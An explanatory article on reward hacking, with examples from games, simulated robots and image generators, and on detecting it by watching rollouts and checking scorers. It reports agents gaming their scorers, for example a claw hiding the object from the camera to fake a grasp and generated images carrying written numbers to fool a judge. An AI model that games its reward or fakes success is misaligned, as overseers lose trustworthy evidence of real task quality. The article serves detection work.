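# Finding reward hacking by watching agent videos and reading model outputs

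## Why a rising reward cannot show that it is being gamed

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises that score but the system is not doing the task its designers intended, or is doing it worse than before. The problem is old, and people have often discovered it simply by watching a video of the system or reading its output.

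One such discovery involved the computer game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, so the agents have to learn to fight together. Jakob Foerster describes the first experiments in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour. Rewards were going up, and the team took this to mean that their agents were learning to win skirmishes. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Once a unit was outside, the game's fairly competent built-in AI took back control of it and did the fighting. Samvelyan and colleagues later changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could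 no longer take over.

The reward itself was probably sound, since the team wanted their side to do well in battle and it did. The problem was who was fighting, which the reward did not measure. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the case as a weakness of the training environment, not as a badly chosen reward. Someone reading the reward chart could not tell the two apart, because the line rises in both cases.

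### Policies, rollouts and proxy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions or outputs, such as how to move an arm given a camera image or what answer to write given a question. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, and it leaves a video, image, transcript or answer that a person can look at. Training code collects a batch of rollouts, scores them, adjusts the policy to make the behaviour in the better-scoring ones more probable, and repeats. It occasionally saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. Day to day, most teams watch the reward curve, which plots the average score against the number of training steps.

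Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, and could earn the same reward by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. A behaviour that earns reward in this way is called an exploit. The best-known early exploit appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race, by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared.

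### When a model keeps the score

In CoastRunners the proxy was a set of scoring rules, and a patient person could have studied them and the course and predicted that the boat would circle in the lagoon. When the score comes from a neural network, there are no such rules to read. Two designs for this kind of reward are common.

The first is the image scorer, a model that rates how well a picture fits a description. CLIP, the usual example, has two parts: one turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other turns an image into a vector of the same length. Its training on pictures with captions makes the two vectors point in similar directions when picture and caption match. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train, among other things, a simulated humanoid on one-sentence descriptions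 such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Write $\mathbf{t}$ for the vector of the sentence, and $\mathbf{v}(s)$ for the vector of a picture that shows the simulation in state $s$. The reward is then the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$R(s) = \frac{\mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{v}(s)}{|\mathbf{t}| \, |\mathbf{v}(s)|}$$

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors leaves only the angle between them. The reward is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. No term in the formula measures whether anything is kneeling. A picture earns reward when its vector lies close to the sentence's vector, and that depends on things unrelated to the task. Rocamonde and colleagues found this with MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car has to get up a hill. With the benchmark's plain line-drawing graphics, they could not train a successful agent on CLIP's reward. When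 they added realistic textures to the hill and the car without changing the task, agents succeeded every time under most of the settings they tried.

In the second design, the training code sends the rollout to a generative model and prompts it for a number or a verdict. The model can be a language model, called a language-model judge in this role, or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a system for robot training, the model writes ordinary text and a fixed program converts it into a numerical or yes/no reward. For written answers, *Vero* (2026) prompts the model for a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10.

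Such verdicts can be over-optimistic. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model, when asked a plain yes/no question, passed a fair number of robot attempts that had failed. The remedy was to count an attempt as a success only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8.

Wrongly reporting success, even occasionally, matters more when the verdicts are used for training than when someone only reads them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm trained on an assembly task with a nut, using only a vision-language model's yes/no verdict as reward. Over five runs the reward rose, but the simulator, which could measure true success, never recorded any. In tasks of this kind, the model often labelled an attempt successful when the arm had only picked up the object. When Gumbsch and colleagues later tuned the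 model's instructions on a handful of demonstrations, they gave correctly rejecting unfinished attempts a hundred times the weight of correctly recognizing finished ones. This is sensible because missing a success slows learning, while rewarding a failure trains the arm toward the wrong goal.

### Quality, bias and noise

It helps to write the score as a sum, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a controlled study of language-model judges:

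$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

True quality is how well the rollout does what the designers want. Bias is what the scorer systematically adds or subtracts because of something else, such as an answer's length or the camera angle. Noise is random variation in the score.

Noise is a smaller concern than bias here because averaging reduces it. If the noise on a single rollout has a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in the average of 400 independent rollouts has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Averaging does not reduce bias, so a team that scores more rollouts gets a smoother reward curve that is just as biased.

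Bias in a scorer is dangerous when it differs between behaviours. By contrast, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers a scorer that adds the same constant to everything. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks rollouts by true quality, so optimisation has no error to exploit. Now suppose a judge sees two answers to the same question and favours a confident style. The first answer has a quality of 6 and scores 6. The second has a quality of 4 but scores 7, because the judge adds 3 points for its confident style. Training favours the higher score, so answers like the second become more common even if the policy contains no knowledge of the judge's weakness.

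Now take two invented training runs, scored out of 10, with the noise already averaged away:

| Training step | Average score in both runs | Run A: quality + bias | Run B: quality + bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.0 + 0.5 | 4.0 + 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.0 + 0.5 | 5.5 + 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.5 | 7.0 + 0.5 | 5.0 + 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 + 0.5 | 3.5 + 4.8 |

The policy nearly doubles in quality in Run A and ends up worse than it started in Run B, yet the two runs have identical reward curves. No statistical analysis of the curves could tell the runs apart, because the team observes only one number per step, and that number is the sum of two unknowns. A sudden jump might be a good reason for suspicion, but a policy that has just worked out how to do the task can also produce one.

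Run B also improves at first, which is partly why these cases are deceptive. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as the typical course. Early in training, a high proxy reward does go along with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, of which the scorer saw few examples in its own training, and a high reward no longer indicates quality. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. So a team that checked its scorer carefully at the start and found it accurate may have learned little about how it will behave 3,000 steps later.

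Not every run follows that course. Wahi lists other possibilities from earlier work, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Quality can also stay flat. In one case Wahi reports, an automatic process rewrote a prompt without changing the model's weights. One revision raised the share of outputs whose reasoning a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

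### A guarantee that needs a trustworthy reward

Designers often give extra reward for progress towards a goal. This practice, called reward shaping, is generally risky because it can change which policy is best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) shows this with CoastRunners, where the points worked as shaping rewards. One well-known method adds an imperfect signal to a reward without this kind of damage.

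Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the safe form of reward shaping. It gives each state an estimated value, or potential, $\Phi(s)$, and adds only the discounted change in potential from one state to the next, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the discounted additions over a rollout of $T$ steps sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the first term vanishes in endless tasks if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, or in tasks that end if every final state has zero potential. The shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

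A second exploit from the StarCraft benchmark shows why the cancelling is useful. The benchmark's designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields, which on some units grow back. Samvelyan recalls that the policies learned to repeatedly let the shields recover and shoot them down again, when they could have finished the enemy off. If the reward had been the change in a potential that falls as the enemy's health and shields rise, each recovery would have lowered the agents' reward by about as much as the next round of damage raised it.

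The same difference appears when the signal comes from a model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a small vision-language model compare pairs of images from robot tasks, and trained a scorer on its preferences. They tested two ways of using the scorer, each alongside a true reward for completing the task. Adding its output directly to the reward helped in some tasks but interfered with learning in three (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch). Using it as a potential sped up learning in all three. In a further test on opening a door, they replaced the model with artificial labels that were always wrong, and the policy still learned to earn the true reward.

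This is an impressive tolerance for error, but it guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward remains the best. Müller and Kudenko had an original reward worth protecting. A team that trains on CLIP's similarity score or a judge's mark out of 10 usually has no other reward. The model's score is the reward, so the best policy is by definition the one that scores highest, even if it does so through exploits.

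### The need for a second view

Such a team needs evidence about quality that does not come from the scorer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls an improving proxy a hypothesis about quality. It advises tracking how closely the proxy agrees with an independent signal on a fixed set of examples, and treating weakening agreement during a rise in the score as an incident, even if the system has not yet crossed any threshold.

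The independent signal can take several forms. Rocamonde and colleagues used the simulator's own reward where one existed. They also collected pictures of states that people had labelled as reaching the goal or not, and checked whether CLIP's reward distinguished them. For tasks without a true reward, a person watched the rollouts and counted how many time steps the agent spent doing the task. A second model can also provide the signal if it does not share the first one's bias. If a second judge overrated confident style as much as the first, it would also give the final checkpoint of run B an 8.3, and their agreement would not be evidence that the score was right.

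Human inspection, in which a person looks directly at rollouts instead of scores or charts, is one of these independent views. People are slow and have their own biases, but they can notice things that nobody thought to measure. Foerster's team could easily have plotted how long each unit stayed inside the controlled area, which would have made the exploit obvious, but they had no reason to do so until they had seen the agents leave.

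## Watching agent videos: poses and camera tricks that satisfy an image scorer

A policy can learn to exploit the fact that a video shows only what the camera recorded. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train policies without anyone writing a reward function. A person watched two short clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the one that came closer to the goal. An algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the policy on it, and selected new pairs of clips for which it was least certain which one the person would pick. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

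Grasping went less well, because the policy learned to put the robot's claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators were fooled, so the reward function fitted to their choices rewarded this behavior. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, attribute the mistake to the single camera view. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

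This case is awkward for anyone who relies on inspection, because people watched videos throughout training and their judgements were the reward. A colleague reviewing the same clips would probably have made the same mistake, because they would have had the same information. The white lines helped because they added information that the videos had lacked.

### How a gap disappears from the picture

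The trick works because a camera image keeps directions and discards distances. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies $x$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $z$ metres in front of the camera appears at the horizontal position

$$u = f\,\frac{x}{z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, a constant of the camera. Take a focal length of 500 pixels and a target 0.10 m to the side at a depth of 1.0 m. The target appears 50 pixels from the centre of the image. A gripper 0.07 m to the side at a depth of 0.7 m also appears 50 pixels from the centre, because it is closer to the axis and closer to the camera in the same proportion. If both are at the camera's height, they fall on the same image point. In reality they are $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.30$ m apart. The same goes for every other position on the straight line from the camera through the target.

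Now put a second camera 1 m to the side of the target, looking across the scene at right angles to the first, with its axis at a depth of 0.85 m. For this camera the difference in depth is a sideways difference:

| Camera | Target appears at | Gripper appears at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 500 × 0.10 / 1.00 = 50 | 500 × 0.07 / 0.70 = 50 | 0 pixels |
| Side | 500 × 0.15 / 1.00 = 75 | 500 × (−0.15) / 1.03 ≈ −73 | 148 pixels |

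The front view contains some other clues. The gripper looks about 1.4 times as large as it would at the target's depth, it may cover part of the target, and its shadow may fall in the wrong place. A careful viewer can use these clues, but a scorer that ignores them will give nearly the same score to every position on the line.

### A predicted exploit in a reaching task

In 2025 a student project at Stanford University tested whether a vision-language model would have the same weakness as the human evaluators. The students used FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a red target, partly because it resembles the claw experiment. They predicted that the gripper would end up in front of the target or behind it. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, supplied the reward as a number.

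In the first phase, before any training, the students placed the gripper in different positions and checked how well the model's reward tracked closeness to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the image, −0.2 when they lay along the camera's line of sight, and 0.1 for random positions. So the reward was informative about sideways errors but close to useless about depth.

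In the second phase they trained a policy on this reward, which took about 35 hours, and ran it on 100 random targets. When they watched the rollouts, they saw the behaviour they had expected. The simulator's coordinates confirmed it, with more than 80% of the final positions in a narrow corridor along the camera's axis. The camera faced the scene diagonally, at 45 degrees, so the errors in the two horizontal coordinates had a correlation of 0.90. The model gave high scores, but the arm finished close enough to count as a success in only 7% of the rollouts. The students had earlier solved the same task with an ordinary reward, so the training method was not at fault.

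The students then tried a fix they describe as randomizing the camera angle. In practice, half of the parallel copies of the simulation rendered a front view for the scorer and half rendered a side view. A gripper hanging in front of the target looks fine from the front but wrong from the side, so only positions near the target score well in both views. Success rose to 41%, the corridor disappeared, and 95% of rollouts ended within 0.12 units of the target (success required 0.05). That is a big improvement, but most attempts still failed, and long training times limited the students to a few runs. They also expected the fix to help little against exploits that don't depend on viewpoint.

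The evidence here is better than for the claw because the students had a prediction, a measurement of the scorer's weakness, and true distances, as well as the videos. Someone who watched only the videos from the scorer's camera might have seen a gripper repeatedly covering a red dot and concluded that the run had gone well.

### Poses that CLIP could and could not teach

Not every failure under an image scorer is an exploit. The humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues trained with CLIP in 2023 illustrates the difference. For each of eight poses, they took the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one team member watched 100 rollouts of 100 steps each. A rollout counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps.

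By this measure, the humanoid succeeded in 100% of rollouts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, standing with raised arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% at putting its hands on its hips, and in 0% at crossing its arms and at standing on one leg.

The five perfect results are more convincing because the checkpoints were chosen for having the highest CLIP reward. If the policy had at some point found a way to get a high reward without kneeling, this method would have tended to select that behaviour. The rater also worked from written criteria that excluded near misses. For kneeling, both knees had to touch the floor, so kneeling in mid-air did not count. Hands on the chest did not count as hands on hips, and hands that merely touched did not count as crossed arms.

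The humanoid's success rate at kneeling depended heavily on how the scene looked. It was 36% with the simulator's original graphics and camera, and 91% with more realistic textures. It reached 100% when the camera was also changed from one that followed the humanoid to a fixed one angled slightly down at it. The size of the scorer mattered even more. The humanoid learned to kneel every time with the largest public CLIP model, but never with three smaller ones.

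Rocamonde and colleagues blame the remaining failures on limits of the scorer and the simulator. A humanoid with crossed arms or hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and they suspect CLIP could not tell such poses apart. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. They do not call any of these failures reward hacking.

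### Telling a blunt scorer from an exploited one

They were right not to, given the evidence they had. A success rate of 0% can mean that the body cannot do the task, or that the policy has found a wrong pose that the scorer rates highly. It can also mean that the scorer gives the right pose and the starting pose about the same score, which leaves training without a useful signal. A video of a humanoid standing with its arms in an odd position is consistent with all three explanations.

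For crossed arms, the simplest test is to set the humanoid's joints by hand, render the picture and score it with CLIP. If the picture scores no better than plain standing, the scorer isn't sensitive enough to pick out the pose. If the policy's wrong pose scores higher than the correct one, training is leading the policy away from the task. Rocamonde and colleagues did something close to this for kneeling with their labelled images, which also gave them a less laborious substitute for rating rollouts. The gap between CLIP's scores for kneeling and non-kneeling images grew with model size. For standing on one leg, it would make more sense to check first whether any controller can keep the humanoid balanced.

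The score also helps show whether a failed robot was reward hacking. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks using only a model's estimates of progress as reward. For each task, they then plotted the success perceived by the scorer against the robot's actual success. They call it reward hacking when perceived success is high but actual success is low. When both are low, they call the failure signal-limited, meaning that the scorer correctly rated the robot as failing, but its reward was too flat or too noisy to learn from.

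A video alone often can't show whether an agent is exploiting its scorer or just failing at the task. Schroeder and colleagues describe robots that hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle while the scorer correctly gave them low progress scores. When they trained a version of the scorer almost entirely on expert demonstrations, robots hovered near objects because hovering earned an inflated score. Since the two kinds of hovering would look alike on screen, it helps to display the score next to the video. OpenAI did this in 2017 for its Atari agents, with a bar at the edge of each frame that showed how much human approval the agent predicted.

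By this standard the FetchReach arm was hacking its reward, since it scored highly and missed. It is less clear whether stopping short scored higher than reaching the target. If the scorer barely detects depth, training will teach the arm the right direction but not the right depth, and this alone would spread the final positions along the camera's axis. To show that the policy gained by stopping short, the students would have had to find that those positions scored higher than the target itself. Another camera view is the remedy if the policy only lacks information about depth, but if stopping short scores higher, the scorer's error has to be corrected.

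### What robots have done to satisfy newer scorers

In the same experiments, Schroeder and colleagues compared their scorer with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest general models. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks with their scorer, seven with GPT-5, and five with Gemini. Most failures under the general models were reward hacking in the sense above.

The comparison with true success showed that something was wrong. To find out what, the team reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. With GPT-5 as the scorer, the largest group, 42%, were cases where the model reported a success that the images contradicted. For example, it might mistake an object that had disappeared from view for one the robot had lifted, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp. The share was 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9% for the scorer built by Schroeder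 and colleagues. These shares are rough because the 100 rollouts were spread over all the methods. Policies learned to arrange objects, or the camera, in ways that produced confident reports of success. They could move the camera because one of the cameras sits on the robot's wrist.

*RoboReward* (2026), a project to build better scorers for robots, documents similar errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to pull out a drawer but failed to grasp the handle and left it shut. It also gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel but was still holding it above the towel. Another robot opened its drawer properly and got only 2 out of 5. A policy could exploit mistakes like these, but the examples don't show that one learned to, which would require the wrongly rewarded behaviour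 to become more common during training.

Image scorers often report success too early. Gumbsch and colleagues showed this in a nut-assembly task by comparing the model's verdicts with the simulator's true reward at each moment of a single rollout. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) combines a vision-language success check with a reward for exploration. Without the check, the exploration reward may favour arm movements that look like an expert's but never complete the interaction with the object. In the same work, asking the model about the last frame of each attempt worked worse than choosing a more informative frame. A person who skips to the end of a video may also miss the most informative moment.

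### The right movement on the wrong object

All of these failures should show up in the true success rate, if there is one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that does not. The team trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using as reward the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. In simulation, true success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. Over the same training, the share of a checkpoint's rollouts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. When the team trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

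A natural guess is that Robometer preferred the wrong drawer. It did not. On the starting policy's rollouts, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. But the average over all rollouts was only 0.32, because most attempts got nowhere and scored low. If training is mild, the new share of an outcome $c$ is approximately

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \approx p_{\text{old}}(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

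where $\bar r_c$ is the average score of that outcome, $\bar r$ is the average score of all rollouts, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training method holds the policy to its starting behaviour. An outcome grows if it scores above average. With $\beta = 1$, to take a simple value, successes would go from 17.2% to about 22.7% and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to about 18.2%, both at the expense of the attempts that got nowhere.

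So comparing the wrong behaviour with the right one, as suggested above for crossed arms, is too lenient a test. A wrong behaviour can spread even if the scorer ranks it slightly below the right one, as long as it scores higher than most of what the policy currently does. The scorer had looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognize. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

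A wrong behaviour has to outscore the behaviour it would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy picked a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the right comparison was between those two. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements of the cubes would go wrong. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared.

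Luo and colleagues found all this from the simulator's records of joints and contacts rather than by watching videos. A viewer could have found it too, since the open upper drawer is visible. But the movement looks competent, and someone who has watched forty drawers slide open may stop checking which drawer it is. On a physical robot, the same policies opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training on Robometer and 24.2% after. There are no simulator records for those trials, and Luo and colleagues suggest that a person label the videos.

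They would have the person do this before training begins. The team runs the starting policy a few hundred times (120 to 512 in their studies) and labels each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure. They then compare the average scores. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the rollouts they would replace, training will probably make those failures more common. This prediction held in all nine studies where they tried it. But somebody has to think of the wrong-object category first. The check would have missed the claw unless "looks grasped but isn't" had been one of the labels.

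Luo and colleagues also found a fix that can be used in simulation. After each rollout, they return every object the instruction does not mention to its starting position, render the pictures again, and score those with Robometer. The robot then gets no credit for opening the upper drawer, because that drawer has not moved in the new pictures. After training on this reward, wrong-drawer failures were at 16%, close to their starting rate.

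### Games: staying where the reward is

In the best-known cases from games, which involve other kinds of reward, the agent visibly stays in one small area, a symptom that the robot cases mostly lack. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder because the key is within reach from there. Finishing the level would have ended the rewards, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that almost catching the suspect also earned a reward.

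A Pokémon agent described by Dharna and colleagues also got stuck. To encourage exploration, its developer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had seen before. It left the first room quickly, which looked promising, but then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden saw that this spot had animated water, flowers and people walking about, so the screen kept changing while the agent went nowhere. Raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen solved the problem.

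The same collection includes a NetHack agent that a lack of movement would not have given away. Klissarov and colleagues trained it in 2024, with rewards distilled from a language model's judgements of progress, to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon. It succeeded 40% of the time, where earlier methods had often failed altogether. When the team analysed the rollouts, they found that the agent never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold there, and hallucinated. In NetHack, hallucination makes monsters appear as random other characters, and when one looked like the Oracle, the game environment's check counted the task as done. The fault lay in this check, which would normally have been the independent measure of success.

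### What to check in a video

A reviewer should have the instruction and the score at hand, and can then check the following:

- Does it still look right from another angle? The claw and the FetchReach arm both looked right from the scorer's camera. Recorded distances will do if there is no second camera.
- Did the object itself move? Scorers in the study by Schroeder and colleagues took closeness for a grasp, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks for a closed drawer.
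- Was it the object in the instruction? The robots that Luo and colleagues trained opened a drawer neatly, but often the one above.
- Which near misses do not count? It is best to write these down before watching, as Rocamonde and colleagues did for hands that touch without crossing.
- Has the robot finished and let go? The toy monkey was still in the gripper when it earned 5 out of 5.
- What is the score doing while the agent hovers, paces or stays put? If it is high, the agent may have found its top rung or its flowers. If it is low, the agent is probably just stuck.
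- If the success rate is surprisingly good, how does the agent get there? The NetHack agent reached the Oracle without leaving the first level.

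## Looking at generated images: written words, garish colour and broken shapes

An image generator can learn from a scorer in much the same way as a robot. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture is left. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues treated each removal as an action. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, took 50 steps per picture, and the reward came only at the end, when a scorer rated the finished image. Training then changed the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

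$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the unfinished picture with $t$ steps to go, $x_0$ is the finished picture and $r$ is its reward. In words, all the steps that led to a picture become more probable if the picture scored well. In practice, Black and colleagues rescaled each reward by the average and spread for its prompt, so training reinforced a picture only if it beat the usual score for that prompt. They made 256 pictures, updated the generator, and repeated.

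### Eight turtles and the word "six"

One of their rewards was supposed to make pictures match their prompts without any human labelling:

1. The generator makes a picture from a prompt, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, receives the picture with the question "what is happening in this image?" and outputs a short description.
3. BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, compares the description with the prompt. The result is the reward.

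They used the recall version of BERTScore. It looks up the best match in the description for each word of the prompt, and averages the matches:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are vectors of length 1 for the words of the prompt and of the description.

This worked well for prompts about animals doing things. The pictures came to match these prompts much more closely, even ones like the dolphin on a bike, where the original generator had never succeeded. But it failed when the prompts asked for a given number of animals, because the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

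LLaVA relied on the writing in the picture for the number of animals, an understandable mistake because writing usually agrees with what a picture shows, as a label does with what is in the jar. Black and colleagues call the trick a typographic attack, a term from earlier work on image models. The last step of the pipeline cannot correct the mistake, because it compares only texts. Recall also has no penalty for extra words, so even an accurate description, such as "eight turtles below the words six turtles", would match the prompt quite well.

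A person spots this at a glance, but a second vision-language model might make the same mistake because it can also read text. To confirm that the writing raised the reward, one could paint over it, leaving the turtles unchanged, and score the picture again to see whether the score drops.

Lettering still causes trouble when it is the task itself. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied generators that earn reward when a text-recognition program can read the requested words, for example on a billboard. With Flow-GRPO, a common training method, the program's score rose to 0.95 out of 1, but the words became huge and the scenes unnatural. *GARDO* (2025) also reports that this method raises the text score but lowers image quality. In the user study for *GDRO*, people who compared several methods picked the untrained generator as the best in quality 33% of the time, and the one with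 the 0.95 score 8% of the time. They judged the trained generators equal in text accuracy in 83% of cases, so most of them did not notice the improvement that came with such a large loss of quality. The program also made the opposite mistake, giving only 0.50 to words that were correct but slanted.

An automatic check would have given a much weaker warning. The style score from a general image-quality model fell only from 3.26 to 3.05 for the generator that people rejected.

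### Pictures that turned into noise

Generated images can also go wrong when the score is accurate. Black and colleagues trained a generator to make images that are hard to compress, using JPEG file size as the reward. The generator first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise to its animals, and eventually produced only noise. The score was correct, because noise is hard to compress, but the reward had no term for keeping an animal in the picture.

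They had no general remedy for this. For each training method, they picked by hand the last checkpoint before the pictures began to deteriorate, and used it for their examples. Another common approach is to penalize the generator for moving away from its original behaviour, but they point to evidence that this may do no better than stopping early. If that is right, good results depend heavily on noticing the decline in time, which people did by eye in this case.

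Some visible changes are hard to interpret. Under the LLaVA reward, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Most pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess in the generator's pretraining data may be cartoons, or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. The style would be an exploit only if the second explanation were true. Scoring photographs and cartoons of the same scenes with LLaVA would help to decide between them.

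### What the metrics missed in Janus-Pro

The most detailed study of such failures so far is by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, a preference scorer based on CLIP and fitted to people's choices between images
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
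- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The eight metrics tracked during training already showed that something was wrong. With HPS as the reward, HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose while measures of whether the picture matched the prompt fell, and this run's metrics collapsed shortly after step 1,200. With the detector or ORM as the reward, the pattern was reversed, and preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell. Combining the rewards gave steadier, moderate gains. Three broader metrics showed no consistent rise under any reward.

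The generator trained on HPS made vivid backgrounds and colours so saturated that the images looked unreal, and adding the detector did not fix this. The detector and ORM produced simplified scenes with the object in the middle. These tendencies are roughly what one would guess from the rewards. More surprisingly, broken shapes appeared under all four, including impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

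### Testing the scorers on flawed images

Hong and colleagues then checked whether scorers could recognize these faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with one image that people had labelled as free of artifacts and one that contained them. A scorer got a full point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. These are some of the results, with their own new scorer in the last row:

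| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| Grounding DINO (objects) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM (match with prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing, without ties, would score between 43% and 57% in about 95% of such tests, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic scorer did slightly worse, which suggests that it tends to give the flawed images higher scores. The flaws themselves may not be the reason, because the two images in a pair can differ in other ways. The flawed ones may also have been more colourful, for example.

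The detector and ORM have a different weakness. They gave the same score to both images in over 70% of pairs, because a chair with a twisted leg still counts as a chair. When the scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher. Training on them therefore does little to push the generator towards broken shapes or away from them.

### A reward made from 200 examples

To supply that pressure, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled images, some clean and some flawed. That is far too few to train a large model from scratch, so they kept an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changed only the question they put to it. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure tried a question on the labelled images, collected the mistakes, had a language model reflect on them and rewrite the question,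 and kept the versions that worked best. After several rounds, the question had become a longer instruction that mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors. It also tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of a "no", relative to both possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

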